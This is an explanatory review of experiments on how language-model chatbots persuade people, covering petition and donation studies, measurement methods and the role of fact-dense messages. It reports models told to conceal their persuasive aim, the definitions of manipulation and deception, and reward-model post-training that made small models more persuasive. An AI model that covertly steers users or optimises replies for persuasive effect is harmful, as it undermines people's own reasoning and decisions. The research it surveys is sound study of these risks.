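# How language models persuade in conversation, and why changed opinions and changed behaviour differ

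## Opinions, intentions and actions

Persuasion by language models means changing what people think or do through a text conversation with an AI system. A large language model is a program that is trained on a very large body of writing and produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. In the usual experiment, researchers pay people to discuss a political or practical question with a model for a few minutes, then check whether their opinions have changed, which they generally have. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) summarises what is probably the largest public experiment so far, in which more than 42,000 people in the United Kingdom talked with 19 different models. Their attitudes moved by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a comparison group.

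Most persuaders, though, want to change opinions as a means to something else, such as votes for a campaign or signatures and money for a charity. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) noted in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that research on AI persuasion had dealt almost entirely with attitudes. They ran experiments in which participants could also sign real petitions and donate real money.

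### Belief, attitude, intention, behaviour

One of those petitions, from the charity Save the Children, asked the British government to stop rising child poverty by scrapping the two-child limit. This rule kept families from claiming certain welfare payments for a third or later child. Suppose a woman comes across the petition.

She may believe that the limit pushes families into poverty. A belief is something a person takes to be true, whether or not it is. Her attitude is how favourably she judges something, such as the petition, the policy behind it, or Save the Children itself. Beliefs and attitudes often align, but she could accept that the limit makes families poorer and still oppose the petition because she would rather see the money go to schools. In everyday speech, "opinion" covers both beliefs and attitudes.

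Her intention is what she says she will do, for instance sign the petition this evening. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, describe intentions as instructions that people give themselves, and they count both what a person has decided and how committed she is as part of the intention. Her behaviour is what she does, which for this petition meant going to a separate website, entering a first name, a last name and an email address, agreeing to receive updates and clicking the button. Hackenburg and colleagues did not count anyone who said yes to signing and then abandoned the form. Such a person had an intention, at least for a moment, but did not act on it.

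*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes general attitudes toward a policy, group or institution from attitudes toward performing a particular act. The woman may care a great deal about child poverty but dislike giving a charity her email address, and only that dislike is about signing.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Researchers differ in how broadly they use the word "persuasion". Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, limits it to changing minds by giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist. This broader definition covers both rational persuasion and manipulation, and it suits the experiments better because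 a model instructed to win someone over may well mix the two.

El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion as influencing people with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception, which means planting a false belief, is in their definitions a special case of manipulation. A chatbot that gives the woman a published estimate of how many children the limit affects, and names its source, gives her a reason she can check. If it invents the estimate, it deceives her. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on concealment. It argues that manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions, and that its most dangerous forms work on people who do not fully realise how or why their judgement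 is shifting.

The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to apply. The same speaker can use both, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. Emotional appeals are particularly hard to classify. A true account of a child who goes to school hungry stirs pity, but it is also relevant to a decision about child poverty, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotional information into account. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counts transparent goals among the marks of rational persuasion. In the petition experiments, the models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, so even a conversation made up entirely of accurate facts did not meet that standard.

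Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They argue that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because it tries to get around her capacity to reason. It does further harm if it changes her mind or her conduct in a way that is bad for her. Honest persuasion can also lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is convinced by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

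European law gives most weight to the outcome. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion has to work by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that these conditions must all be met. A deceptive chat that changes an opinion but is unlikely to lead to a harmful decision therefore falls outside the ban.

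### What a persuasive conversation consists of

Before the participant types anything, the model receives a system prompt, which contains written instructions that the participant does not see. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the system prompt for every persuasive conversation opened with the same passage, which instructed the model to get the participant to sign a particular petition. In the second of their two experiments, a further passage set the strategy. One version instructed the model to give new facts and expert findings about the issue, and another instructed it to help the participant make a concrete plan for acting. Researchers can therefore change the strategy by swapping a few paragraphs of text, without changing the model.

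The participant and the model then exchange messages. These conversations lasted 2 to 10 turns, where a turn is one message and the reply to it, and averaged 4.9 turns and about seven minutes. Unlike a leaflet or an advertisement, the model can respond to what the participant says. If the woman objects that people should only have as many children as they can afford, the model's next message can answer that objection and drop the points she has already accepted. El-Sayed and colleagues consider this real-time adjustment one reason conversational AI poses a new kind of risk.

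Participants rate how far they support the petition and the organisation behind it, talk with the model, give the same ratings again, and then get the chance to sign. The researchers randomly assign them to a persuasive conversation or a control conversation on a neutral subject; Hackenburg and colleagues used fluoride, recycling, antibiotics and artificial sweeteners. The control group matters because people may change their ratings, and some will sign the petition, for reasons unrelated to the model's arguments.

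Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, talked with a model for at least five turns, and rated the belief again. They then faced two tasks, one asking them to commit in principle and the other to commit money. The comparison group read static information cards instead of chatting. The cards also favoured one side, so this design measures how much more a conversation persuades than one-sided reading material does. A neutral chat gives a baseline with no persuasion, so the same model could look stronger against one baseline than against the other.

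### Attitudes as predictors of action

Early social psychologists mostly assumed that attitudes guide behaviour. Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford, published the best-known challenge in 1934. He had travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of strong prejudice against Chinese people. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later he wrote to the same businesses asking whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 92% said no.

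The study has a well-known flaw, which Dillehay pointed out in 1973 and Ajzen and colleagues recount: the person who served the couple may not have been the person who answered the letter. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers misread LaPiere, who was criticizing the use of questionnaires to measure attitudes. LaPiere used "true attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, and he doubted that written answers could reveal it. The same doubt applies to the experiments with language models, which measure attitudes by ratings on a screen.

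A 1937 study by Corey avoids Dillehay's problem because the same people supplied both measures. Corey asked college students about their attitudes toward cheating, then let them mark their own tests and looked at who cheated. Their attitudes had virtually no correlation with their cheating. By the late 1960s at least 45 studies had compared what people said with what they did. Allan Wicker reviewed this literature in 1969 and wrote that the correlations are "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. At .30, differences in attitude account for only 9% of the differences in behaviour. Wicker also questioned whether people have stable underlying attitudes at all. Kelman replied in 1974 that the review relied heavily on experiments and neglected surveys, where the evidence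 for consistency was much stronger.

Ajzen and colleagues favour the explanation that the two measures differ in how general they are. General attitudes correlate well with a pattern of behaviour but poorly with any single act. The woman's concern about child poverty may predict fairly well how often she donates, signs, votes or volunteers on the issue over several years, but only poorly whether she fills in one form today. To predict that, a researcher has to ask what she thinks of filling in the form.

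Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, built this requirement into a model that became one of the field's most influential. In the theory, behaviour follows from intention if the act is under the person's control. Intention depends on three things: the person's attitude toward the act, the subjective norm (the social pressure they feel to do it or not) and perceived behavioural control (how easy or hard they expect it to be). All the measures have to match the act. To predict gifts to the Red Cross, Ajzen would ask about intentions to give money to the Red Cross, not about giving money in general or helping the Red Cross in general.

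The woman is therefore more likely to sign the petition if she thinks signing is worthwhile, if people she respects would expect her to sign, and if the form looks quick. A conversation about the harm done by the two-child limit could improve her opinion of the policy change without altering any of these.

### When the attitude or the intention changes

Predicting behaviour from an existing attitude is a different problem from knowing what happens to behaviour after that attitude changes. Festinger (1964), in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, complained that psychologists had hardly studied what happens after attitudes change. After a long search he had found only three studies on it, one of doubtful relevance.

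In one study, interviewers gave mothers of babies a pamphlet that argued for starting toilet training at 24 months. Right after reading it, the mothers favoured starting 2.3 months later than they had before, and six months on the difference was still 1.6 months. About a year after the first interview, the researchers asked when training had begun. The pamphlet group had started 1.2 months later than their original opinions implied, and a control group that never saw the pamphlet had started 2.0 months later. The change of opinion lasted but did not affect when the mothers started training. Another study compared lectures on dental care. After the most frightening lecture, 76% of the audience were worried about their teeth and gums, compared with 46% after the mildest. But only 28% of those who heard the most frightening lecture moved toward the recommended way of brushing, compared with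 50% of those who heard the mildest.

These studies are small. The toilet-training comparison had 34 mothers in each group, and in both cases people reported their own behaviour. Festinger warned against concluding that persuasion backfires. He suggested, while admitting he had no data, that a change of opinion caused by a single message is unstable because the person returns to the surroundings that produced the old opinion and behaviour.

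The evidence on intentions is now much better. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a control condition, then compared how the two groups behaved. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) and changed behaviour by 0.36. Psychologists call the first effect medium to large and the second small to medium. Strengthening people's intentions therefore did change their behaviour, but by only a little over half as much.

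Studies that only observe people suggest a closer link. Across 422 such studies with 82,107 participants, intentions explained 28% of the variation in later behaviour, according to a 2002 analysis by Sheeran that Prestwich (2015) reports. One likely reason for the difference is that people who intend to do something often have other characteristics, such as habits, that make them more likely to do it. A woman who regularly signs petitions will both intend to sign the next one and sign it, but persuading someone else to intend to sign does not give that person her habit.

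Most of the gap between intention and behaviour comes from people who mean to act but do not, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". Some forget. In one experiment, 8% of young, healthy participants failed to carry out an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and the figure rose to 24% when something else divided their attention. Others miss the chance to act, put it off or have second thoughts when the time comes.

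A petition form that opens as soon as the chat ends removes several of these obstacles, since participants have little time to forget and can sign immediately. But their decision to sign may still not depend on whether the chat changed their opinion. One participant may think better of the cause and close the form, while another, whose views have not changed, signs because nobody had asked them before. A language model that changes people's minds may therefore not change what they do.

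## How opinion change and action are measured

Researchers have to measure opinions and actions in the same people to find out whether a conversation changes one or both. The second of the two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did this with 9,950 people in March 2026. Most experiments on AI persuasion follow a similar sequence.

### One experiment from start to finish

The researchers recruited adults living in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them about £12 an hour. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or a check for automated accounts. They also preregistered the experiment, meaning they filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the most favourable one.

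Software picked one of eight petitions at random for each participant. Participants answered questions about themselves and gave their first ratings of the petition and its sponsor on seven-point scales.

The software also assigned the conversations at random, so the groups differed only by chance, even in things nobody measured, such as mood or a habit of signing petitions. About 2,000 people got a control conversation, and about 1,000 got each of eight persuasion strategies. With eight petitions, each pairing of a strategy with a petition had only about 125 people, so results for a single petition are much less precise than results for all eight together.

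After the second ratings and the chance to sign, participants decided whether 25p of charity money should go to the petition's sponsor, to the charity evaluator GiveWell or to neither. Then they rated how strongly they had experienced the effects the strategies were meant to produce, such as having a concrete plan.

The last step was a debriefing, in which researchers explain what a study was really about. They owed participants this because the models had hidden their purpose. Akbulut and colleagues also had to disclose that they had invented the civic groups, investment funds and food supplements in their experiments. Their debriefing consisted of a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

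A debriefing can also supply data. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book, and some groups had help from a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. Participants could keep the book or swap it for a dollar. The share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points once they learned that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them.

Asking people to rate their opinion before the conversation may affect the rating they give afterwards, because someone who has just given a petition 5 out of 7 may give it 5 again to be consistent. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations about feminism, tried to limit this by asking about the main belief only once beforehand and placing that question among others on social media and climate change.

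### Why the comparison group also talks to a model

A control conversation about recycling or fluoride gives both groups much the same experience apart from the subject and the persuasion. Without it, the comparison group would go straight from the first rating to the petition, while the persuaded group would spend seven minutes typing to a chatbot. Some people would enjoy that, others would find it tiring, and the most impatient would leave, so the groups would differ in more than the arguments. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes the same arrangement in a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues on conspiracy theories, in which everyone had a three-round conversation with a model and the control group's was about something unrelated.

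The groups still differ because the persuaded group has spent several minutes thinking about the petition, which can change a person's opinion without any help from a model. *The AI's Poker Face* dealt with this by having the control group record their own views on the topic in a short audio clip, so the difference between the groups reflects what the model added to participants' own reflection. A campaign deciding whether to use a chatbot at all would learn more from a neutral control, since most people would not record their thoughts if there were no chatbot.

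### Calculating the treatment effect

The treatment effect is the average outcome after a persuasive conversation minus the average after a control conversation. In an invented example with the group sizes of the petition experiment, 420 of 2,000 people sign after a control conversation (21%) and 400 of 1,000 sign after a persuasive one (40%). The treatment effect is 19 percentage points.

A second experiment with different people would give a slightly different figure. The standard error describes how much the difference would typically vary between such repetitions:

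SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

Here p₁ and n₁ are the share who sign and the number of people in the persuaded group, and p₀ and n₀ are the same for the control group. The example gives √(0.40 × 0.60/1,000 + 0.21 × 0.79/2,000), or about 0.018. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The plausible range for the effect is 15.5 to 22.5 points, far above zero.

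An experiment can show clearly that persuasion worked without showing which of two strategies worked better. If 40% of 1,000 people sign after one strategy and 43% of another 1,000 sign after the other, the 3-point difference is smaller than its 4.3-point margin of error, so it could be due to chance.

Published estimates usually come from a regression, a formula that relates the outcome to several things at once. For one strategy and the control group, the formula in the petition experiment amounts to:

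Y = a + bT + c₁P + c₂O + u + e

In words, whether a person signs depends on the conversation she had, her earlier opinions, the petition she was given and chance.

- Y is the outcome, with 1 for a person who signed and 0 for one who did not.
- a is the starting level, the expected share of signers in the control group among people with average earlier ratings.
- T is 1 after a persuasive conversation and 0 after a control conversation, so b is the treatment effect. A value of 0.19 for b means 19 percentage points.
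- P and O are the person's earlier ratings of the petition and the organisation, and c₁ and c₂ give the difference in signing that goes with a higher rating.
- u is an adjustment for the petition, because some petitions attract more signatures than others whatever the model writes.
- e is everything else, such as a dislike of online forms.

Because assignment is random, the simple difference of 19 points is already a fair estimate. The extra terms account for some of the variation unrelated to the conversation, which usually reduces the margin of error.

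The full formula has a separate T for each of the eight strategies, and each of the eight comparisons could produce a false finding by chance. If none of the strategies worked and the comparisons were independent, the probability that at least one would pass the usual 5% test would be about 34%. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter test that limits the expected share of false findings among those reported as real.

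The regression formula depends on the study's design. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The debaters held about twenty conversations each, and many participants took part more than once. The regression for attitudes therefore has terms for the persuader, the participant and the number of conversations the participant had already had. Without the persuader term, twenty conversations with one gifted debater would count as twenty independent pieces of evidence about debaters in general.

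### Percentage points and standard deviations

Researchers often report attitude effects in standard deviations, which lets them compare results from a seven-point scale with results from a 100-point scale. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) measured attitudes toward a policy from 0 to 100. The average rose from 50.1 before the conversation to 60.7 after it. The standard deviation of the first ratings was 25.7, so the rise was about 0.4 standard deviations. This is a change over time, so part of it might have happened without persuasion.

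In a petition experiment, persuasive conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations. These effects are in different units, so the larger number does not mean that behaviour changed more than attitudes.

An effect measured in standard deviations depends on how much people disagreed to begin with. A shift of 5 points on a 100-point scale is 0.2 standard deviations if the ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and 0.5 if nearly everyone already agrees and the standard deviation is 10. An effect measured in percentage points depends on how many people were already close to signing. A slightly persuasive conversation can get many undecided people to sign, while a much more persuasive one may not get anyone in a firmly opposed group to sign.

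Converting signatures to standard deviations does not make them comparable with attitude change. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the share who say yes. If 21% would sign anyway, a rise of 19 percentage points is 0.47 standard deviations. If only 2% would, the same rise is 1.36 standard deviations, even though both cases add 19 signatures per hundred people. Researchers can usefully compare rankings instead, by checking whether the conversations that change attitudes most also produce the most signatures.

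Akbulut and colleagues reported odds ratios, which also need careful reading. In the invented example, 40% of people sign after persuasion and 21% sign without it, so people are 1.9 times as likely to sign after persuasion. The odds ratio is 2.5, because it compares odds of 40 to 60 with odds of 21 to 79.

### What each measure costs and what it can miss

A rating takes a few seconds, and participants face no consequences for exaggerating. The other measures all appear to require more of participants, but only some do.

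| Measure | What it costs the participant | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | A few seconds | Whether the person would do anything about the opinion |
| Stated intention | Nothing, unless someone checks later | Forgetting, second thoughts, polite agreement |
| Petition with name and email | A little time, some privacy, emails from the organisation | Supporters who guard their email address; willingness to do anything harder |
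| Share of a bonus donated | Real money, usually a few pounds at most | Supporters who need the money; giving from savings or income |
| Effortful clicking | Time and boredom | Supporters with little patience; differences among those who reach the limit |
| Product choice | Little if the product is free, more if cash is the alternative | Whether the person would pay full price, or use the product |
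| Mock social media post | A few seconds, with no real audience | The risk of being judged by friends or colleagues |

Two measures with the same name can differ a great deal. Akbulut and colleagues asked people whether they were interested in signing a petition anonymously, which is a smaller commitment than giving a name and an email address. The petition also always matched the participant's final belief. Anyone the model had failed to persuade saw a petition for the opposite side, so she could not sign one for the side the model had argued for. Belief change is thus partly built into this measure of behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues offered people their assigned petition regardless of how they had rated it. This design is better for studying how opinion change and action differ, because someone could sign without having changed her mind, or change her mind and not sign.

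Money measures vary just as much. Participants could not keep the 25p of charity money, so their choice shows which charity they preferred but doesn't measure their generosity. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate any part of their own bonus, and randomly varied its size from 50p to £4 to test whether the results held for larger sums. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) asked people in Italy to divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. Participants gave up no real money, so their answers are closer to stated intentions than to donations.

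The clicking task, also from the first petition experiment, asked participants to give effort instead of money. Each click raised 3p for the petition's sponsor, up to 100 clicks (£3). People with no money to spare could still contribute, but the task could not distinguish participants who would have stopped at 100 clicks anyway from those who would have continued.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* measured product choice by recording whether participants picked a sponsored book, then whether they kept it when they could take a dollar instead. Picking a free book may reflect only mild interest, but turning down a dollar to keep it shows that the person values it at a dollar or more. Participants also reported whether they had noticed any steering, so that sales to people who spotted the promotion could be distinguished from sales to people who did not.

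### Threats to the results

Participants may give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. A control conversation does not remove it. Even if the model hides its purpose, someone who has just spent seven minutes hearing about a petition can probably guess what the study is for, while someone who chatted about artificial sweeteners has fewer clues. Any wish to please the researchers would therefore inflate the difference between the groups.

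The available evidence suggests that participants giving the answers they think are expected of them is a smaller problem than it sounds. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites work by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the treatment effects. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) examined the problem in a field experiment during the 2024 US elections. Official records showed that 28% of participants had said they voted when they had not. These people might be especially inclined to give respectable answers, but the treatment effects were nearly the same for them as for people who had accurately reported whether they had voted.

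Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that attitude effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people saying what researchers hoped to hear. That argument does not apply to their donation results, which had faded by the follow-up. A better safeguard for measures of action is that acting requires more of people. Anyone can type a false number on a scale without giving anything up, whereas signing to please a researcher means giving a real organisation one's name and email address. But the researchers did not store those details, so they could not check afterwards whether they were genuine.

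Rating scales can also distort results. Someone who gives a petition 7 out of 7 before the conversation cannot go higher afterwards, even if the model makes her far more enthusiastic. This ceiling effect can make persuasion look weak among people who already agree. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 among those with fairly high agreement, but they acknowledge that the second group may simply have had less room to move up the scale.

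Ceilings matter especially when researchers compare attitudes with actions. A supporter who already chose the top of the attitude scale can't score any higher, but she can still go from not signing a petition to signing it. A conversation that strengthened both her attitude and her willingness to act could therefore seem to change only her behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this in the petition experiments and concluded that ceilings did not explain the different patterns. Behaviour also has a ceiling. If 95% of the control group signed, no strategy could raise the signing rate by more than 5 percentage points.

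Dropout, or attrition, can undo the benefits of random assignment. If a model's pushy messages drive away people who dislike the petition, those who remain will sign more often even if nobody was persuaded. In the first petition experiment, 4.0% of participants left after being assigned to a group, and in the second, 2.9% did, with no sign that the rate depended on the model or the strategy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found unequal dropout in two of their four studies, with fewer people leaving the AI and control groups than the human ones. They calculated Lee bounds, which show how far the missing people could have distorted the result.

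To apply the method to the invented example, suppose 98% of the persuaded group finished the study but only 96% of the control group did. About 20 of the 1,000 people who finished in the persuaded group would then have dropped out if they had been in the control group. Nobody knows who they are. If all 20 signed, removing them lowers the signing rate to 38.8%, and if none did, removing them raises it to 40.8%. The effect is therefore between 17.8 and 19.8 points, before allowing for the margin of error, so a dropout gap of this size could not explain the result.

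A more serious limitation, which the design cannot correct for, is that participants are paid for their attention. At £12 an hour, a seven-minute conversation earns a participant £1.40. Both groups receive the money, so it does not bias the comparison between them, but most people who come across a campaign's chatbot will not be paid to talk to it. One expert who commented for Science Media Centre Spain adds that informed consent and a prior briefing also make these experiments unlike a real campaign.

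Payment does not fully explain participants' attention. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants could leave after two turns and still collect a fixed fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. However, they had signed up for a study and set aside time for it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that an open conversation inside a survey changed opinions ten times as much as covert persuasion did. Attention is one plausible reason, but the treatments also differed in other ways.

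Even if each conversation had the same effect outside a survey, far fewer conversations would take place. If one person in 100 agreed to talk, a gain of 19 signatures per 100 conversations would be a gain of 19 per 10,000 people approached.

Finally, the acts measured require little of participants. Hackenburg and colleagues describe their behavioural outcomes as relatively low-cost and leave open whether the results would extend to acts such as vaccination. In the study with human persuaders, participants gave away part of a £1 bonus that came from the study itself. A conversation that persuades someone to give 50p of that bonus may not persuade her to make a monthly payment from her bank account. Harder acts also involve obstacles that filling in an online form does not.

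### Criticism of the single end point

In most experiments, participants answer questions within minutes of a single conversation. Carrillo and colleagues object that this reduces persuasion to a single end point, usually an immediate change of attitude, a stated preference or a voting intention. A person can find an argument compelling but keep her old view, or say she was influenced but not act on it, and a single rating cannot distinguish these cases. In their study, 770 people talked with a model about the same topic once a week for four weeks and answered several questions each time.

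That design can track changes over time, but it lacks some strengths of the petition experiments. Participants estimated how much each conversation had changed their views, and people may not know this accurately. Everyone discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation, so there was no neutral conversation to use as a baseline.

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) want to keep randomised experiments but consider them insufficient. They would count changed behaviour, lasting changes in belief and new habits of looking for information as part of persuasion. They also want to know how people interpret the model they are talking to. In transcripts from the experiment on conspiracy theories, they found that some participants resisted because the chatbot struck them as naive or too trusting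 of official sources, a reason that an unchanged rating would not show.

More follow-up surveys would answer the complaint about timing, but answering the one about interpretation requires access to the conversations, which researchers have reasons to withhold. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published 24 examples and kept the rest private because transcripts often contain personal data and, if labelled with their results, could be used to train more persuasive models.

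## Information density: changing opinions with many facts

Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, whether or not they are true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reported an experiment with more than 42,000 people in which information density was the best predictor of how far a model changed attitudes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then found that it also explained much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders. It is less certain that the number of claims itself changes people's minds.

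### Counting and checking claims

A claim is fact-checkable if someone could look up evidence for or against it. Suppose a model writes to the woman with the petition: "The two-child limit is cruel. It affects a third of the families in your town, and two neighbouring countries have scrapped similar rules." This message contains two fact-checkable claims, one about the town and one about the neighbouring countries. Calling the limit cruel is a moral judgement, so it does not count.

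The Levers experiments produced 668,823 messages, too many for people to check by hand, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the claims in each one. It found 466,769 claims. A second version of GPT-4o, with access to web search, then looked up every claim and rated it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to its sources. The researchers treated a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

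To test this procedure, the Levers researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to do the same work on 198 messages, chosen to cover the full range of claim counts and accuracy. The fact-checkers' counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. The automatic method is good at distinguishing messages with many claims from those with few. However, the correlation does not show that the totals are right, because GPT-4o's counts could always be double the fact-checkers' and still correlate perfectly with them. All 198 messages also came from one version of GPT-4o, so it is less clear how well the method works on messages from other models.

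The measure also gives a trivial statistic the same weight as a decisive one. Despite its name, it is a total for the whole conversation, so longer messages tend to raise it.

Newer models may make many more claims than older ones. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used the same persuasion prompt as the Levers study and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier experiments. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but nobody compared the two models directly.

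### What makes a model more persuasive

The Levers study ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. Its 42,357 participants gave 76,977 responses, as many took part more than once. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 models that argued for it. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right and covered subjects such as healthcare, housing and immigration. Software randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant, so the researchers could compare the effects of all four.

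A conversation with GPT-4o changed attitudes by 2.9 points more than a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the difference was 3.6 points.

**Model size.** Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training), then adjust its behaviour, for example to make it a helpful assistant (post-training). The researchers measured size by the amount of computing used in pre-training. Across all models, the expected gain from moving from computing C₁ to computing C₂ was:

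gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

Ten times as much computing therefore adds about 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much adds about 3.2. These gains are modest for such large increases in computing, given that the leading models of the time moved attitudes by 10.6 points on average. Among commercial models, the relationship between computing and persuasion was too weak to detect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing. OpenAI had changed the post-training between August 2024 and March 2025, but outsiders do not know which change made the later version more persuasive.

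The researchers also post-trained models to be more persuasive, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. The other method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's attitude. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

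The open-source models achieved 7.3 points without reward modelling and 2.3 more with it. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest equipment could therefore build a model about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of the previous year. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, possibly because their draft replies were so alike that choosing among them made little difference.

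**Personalisation.** Tailoring arguments to personal data, a common worry about AI, added only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1. Before the conversation, the researchers gave models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender, education, party and other details. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of tailoring during the conversation, since every model could respond to what participants typed.

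**Instructions.** Each model received one of eight prompts. Conversations using the most basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved attitudes by 8.3 points. A prompt to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. This was more effective than every other strategy, including stories and moral appeals. In the petition experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, fact-based prompts again had an advantage in changing attitudes, but not in getting people to sign.

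Prompts that led to more claims were generally also more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts its plausible range ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of attitude change. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Across all the randomised conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness they produced, and for 75% among commercial models.

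Extra claims explain only a small part of the gain from reward modelling. In the open-source models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.3. The reward model must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by picking the reply that best answered the participant's objection.

The researchers also estimated how far a persuader could move attitudes with the best combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation. The estimate was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2. The most persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 in the typical conversation.

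### Taking the facts away

If models persuade by giving facts, a model that cannot use them should be much less persuasive. Lin and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, with about 6,000 participants in total. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election, participants talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates. According to Nature Asia, the researchers told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the participant's views.

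In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, calls this roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Waldron reports a shift of 1.51 points toward Trump from the chatbot that argued for him, while study co-author Gabriela Czarnek gives 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved supporters of the opposing candidate by about 10 points.

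When the researchers barred the model from using facts, its persuasive effect in Canada fell by more than half. In Poland it fell by 78%, Czarnek told Polskie Radio (*AI chatbots found to influence voters more than traditional ads*, 2025). If the original Polish effect was about 10 points, about 2 points remained.

This is strong evidence that facts matter, because the researchers deliberately removed them, but weaker evidence about how many facts a persuader needs. A ban on facts also leaves a model with less to talk about, and these chatbots seldom used alternatives such as anger, social pressure or personal testimony. They may have been bad at persuading without evidence.

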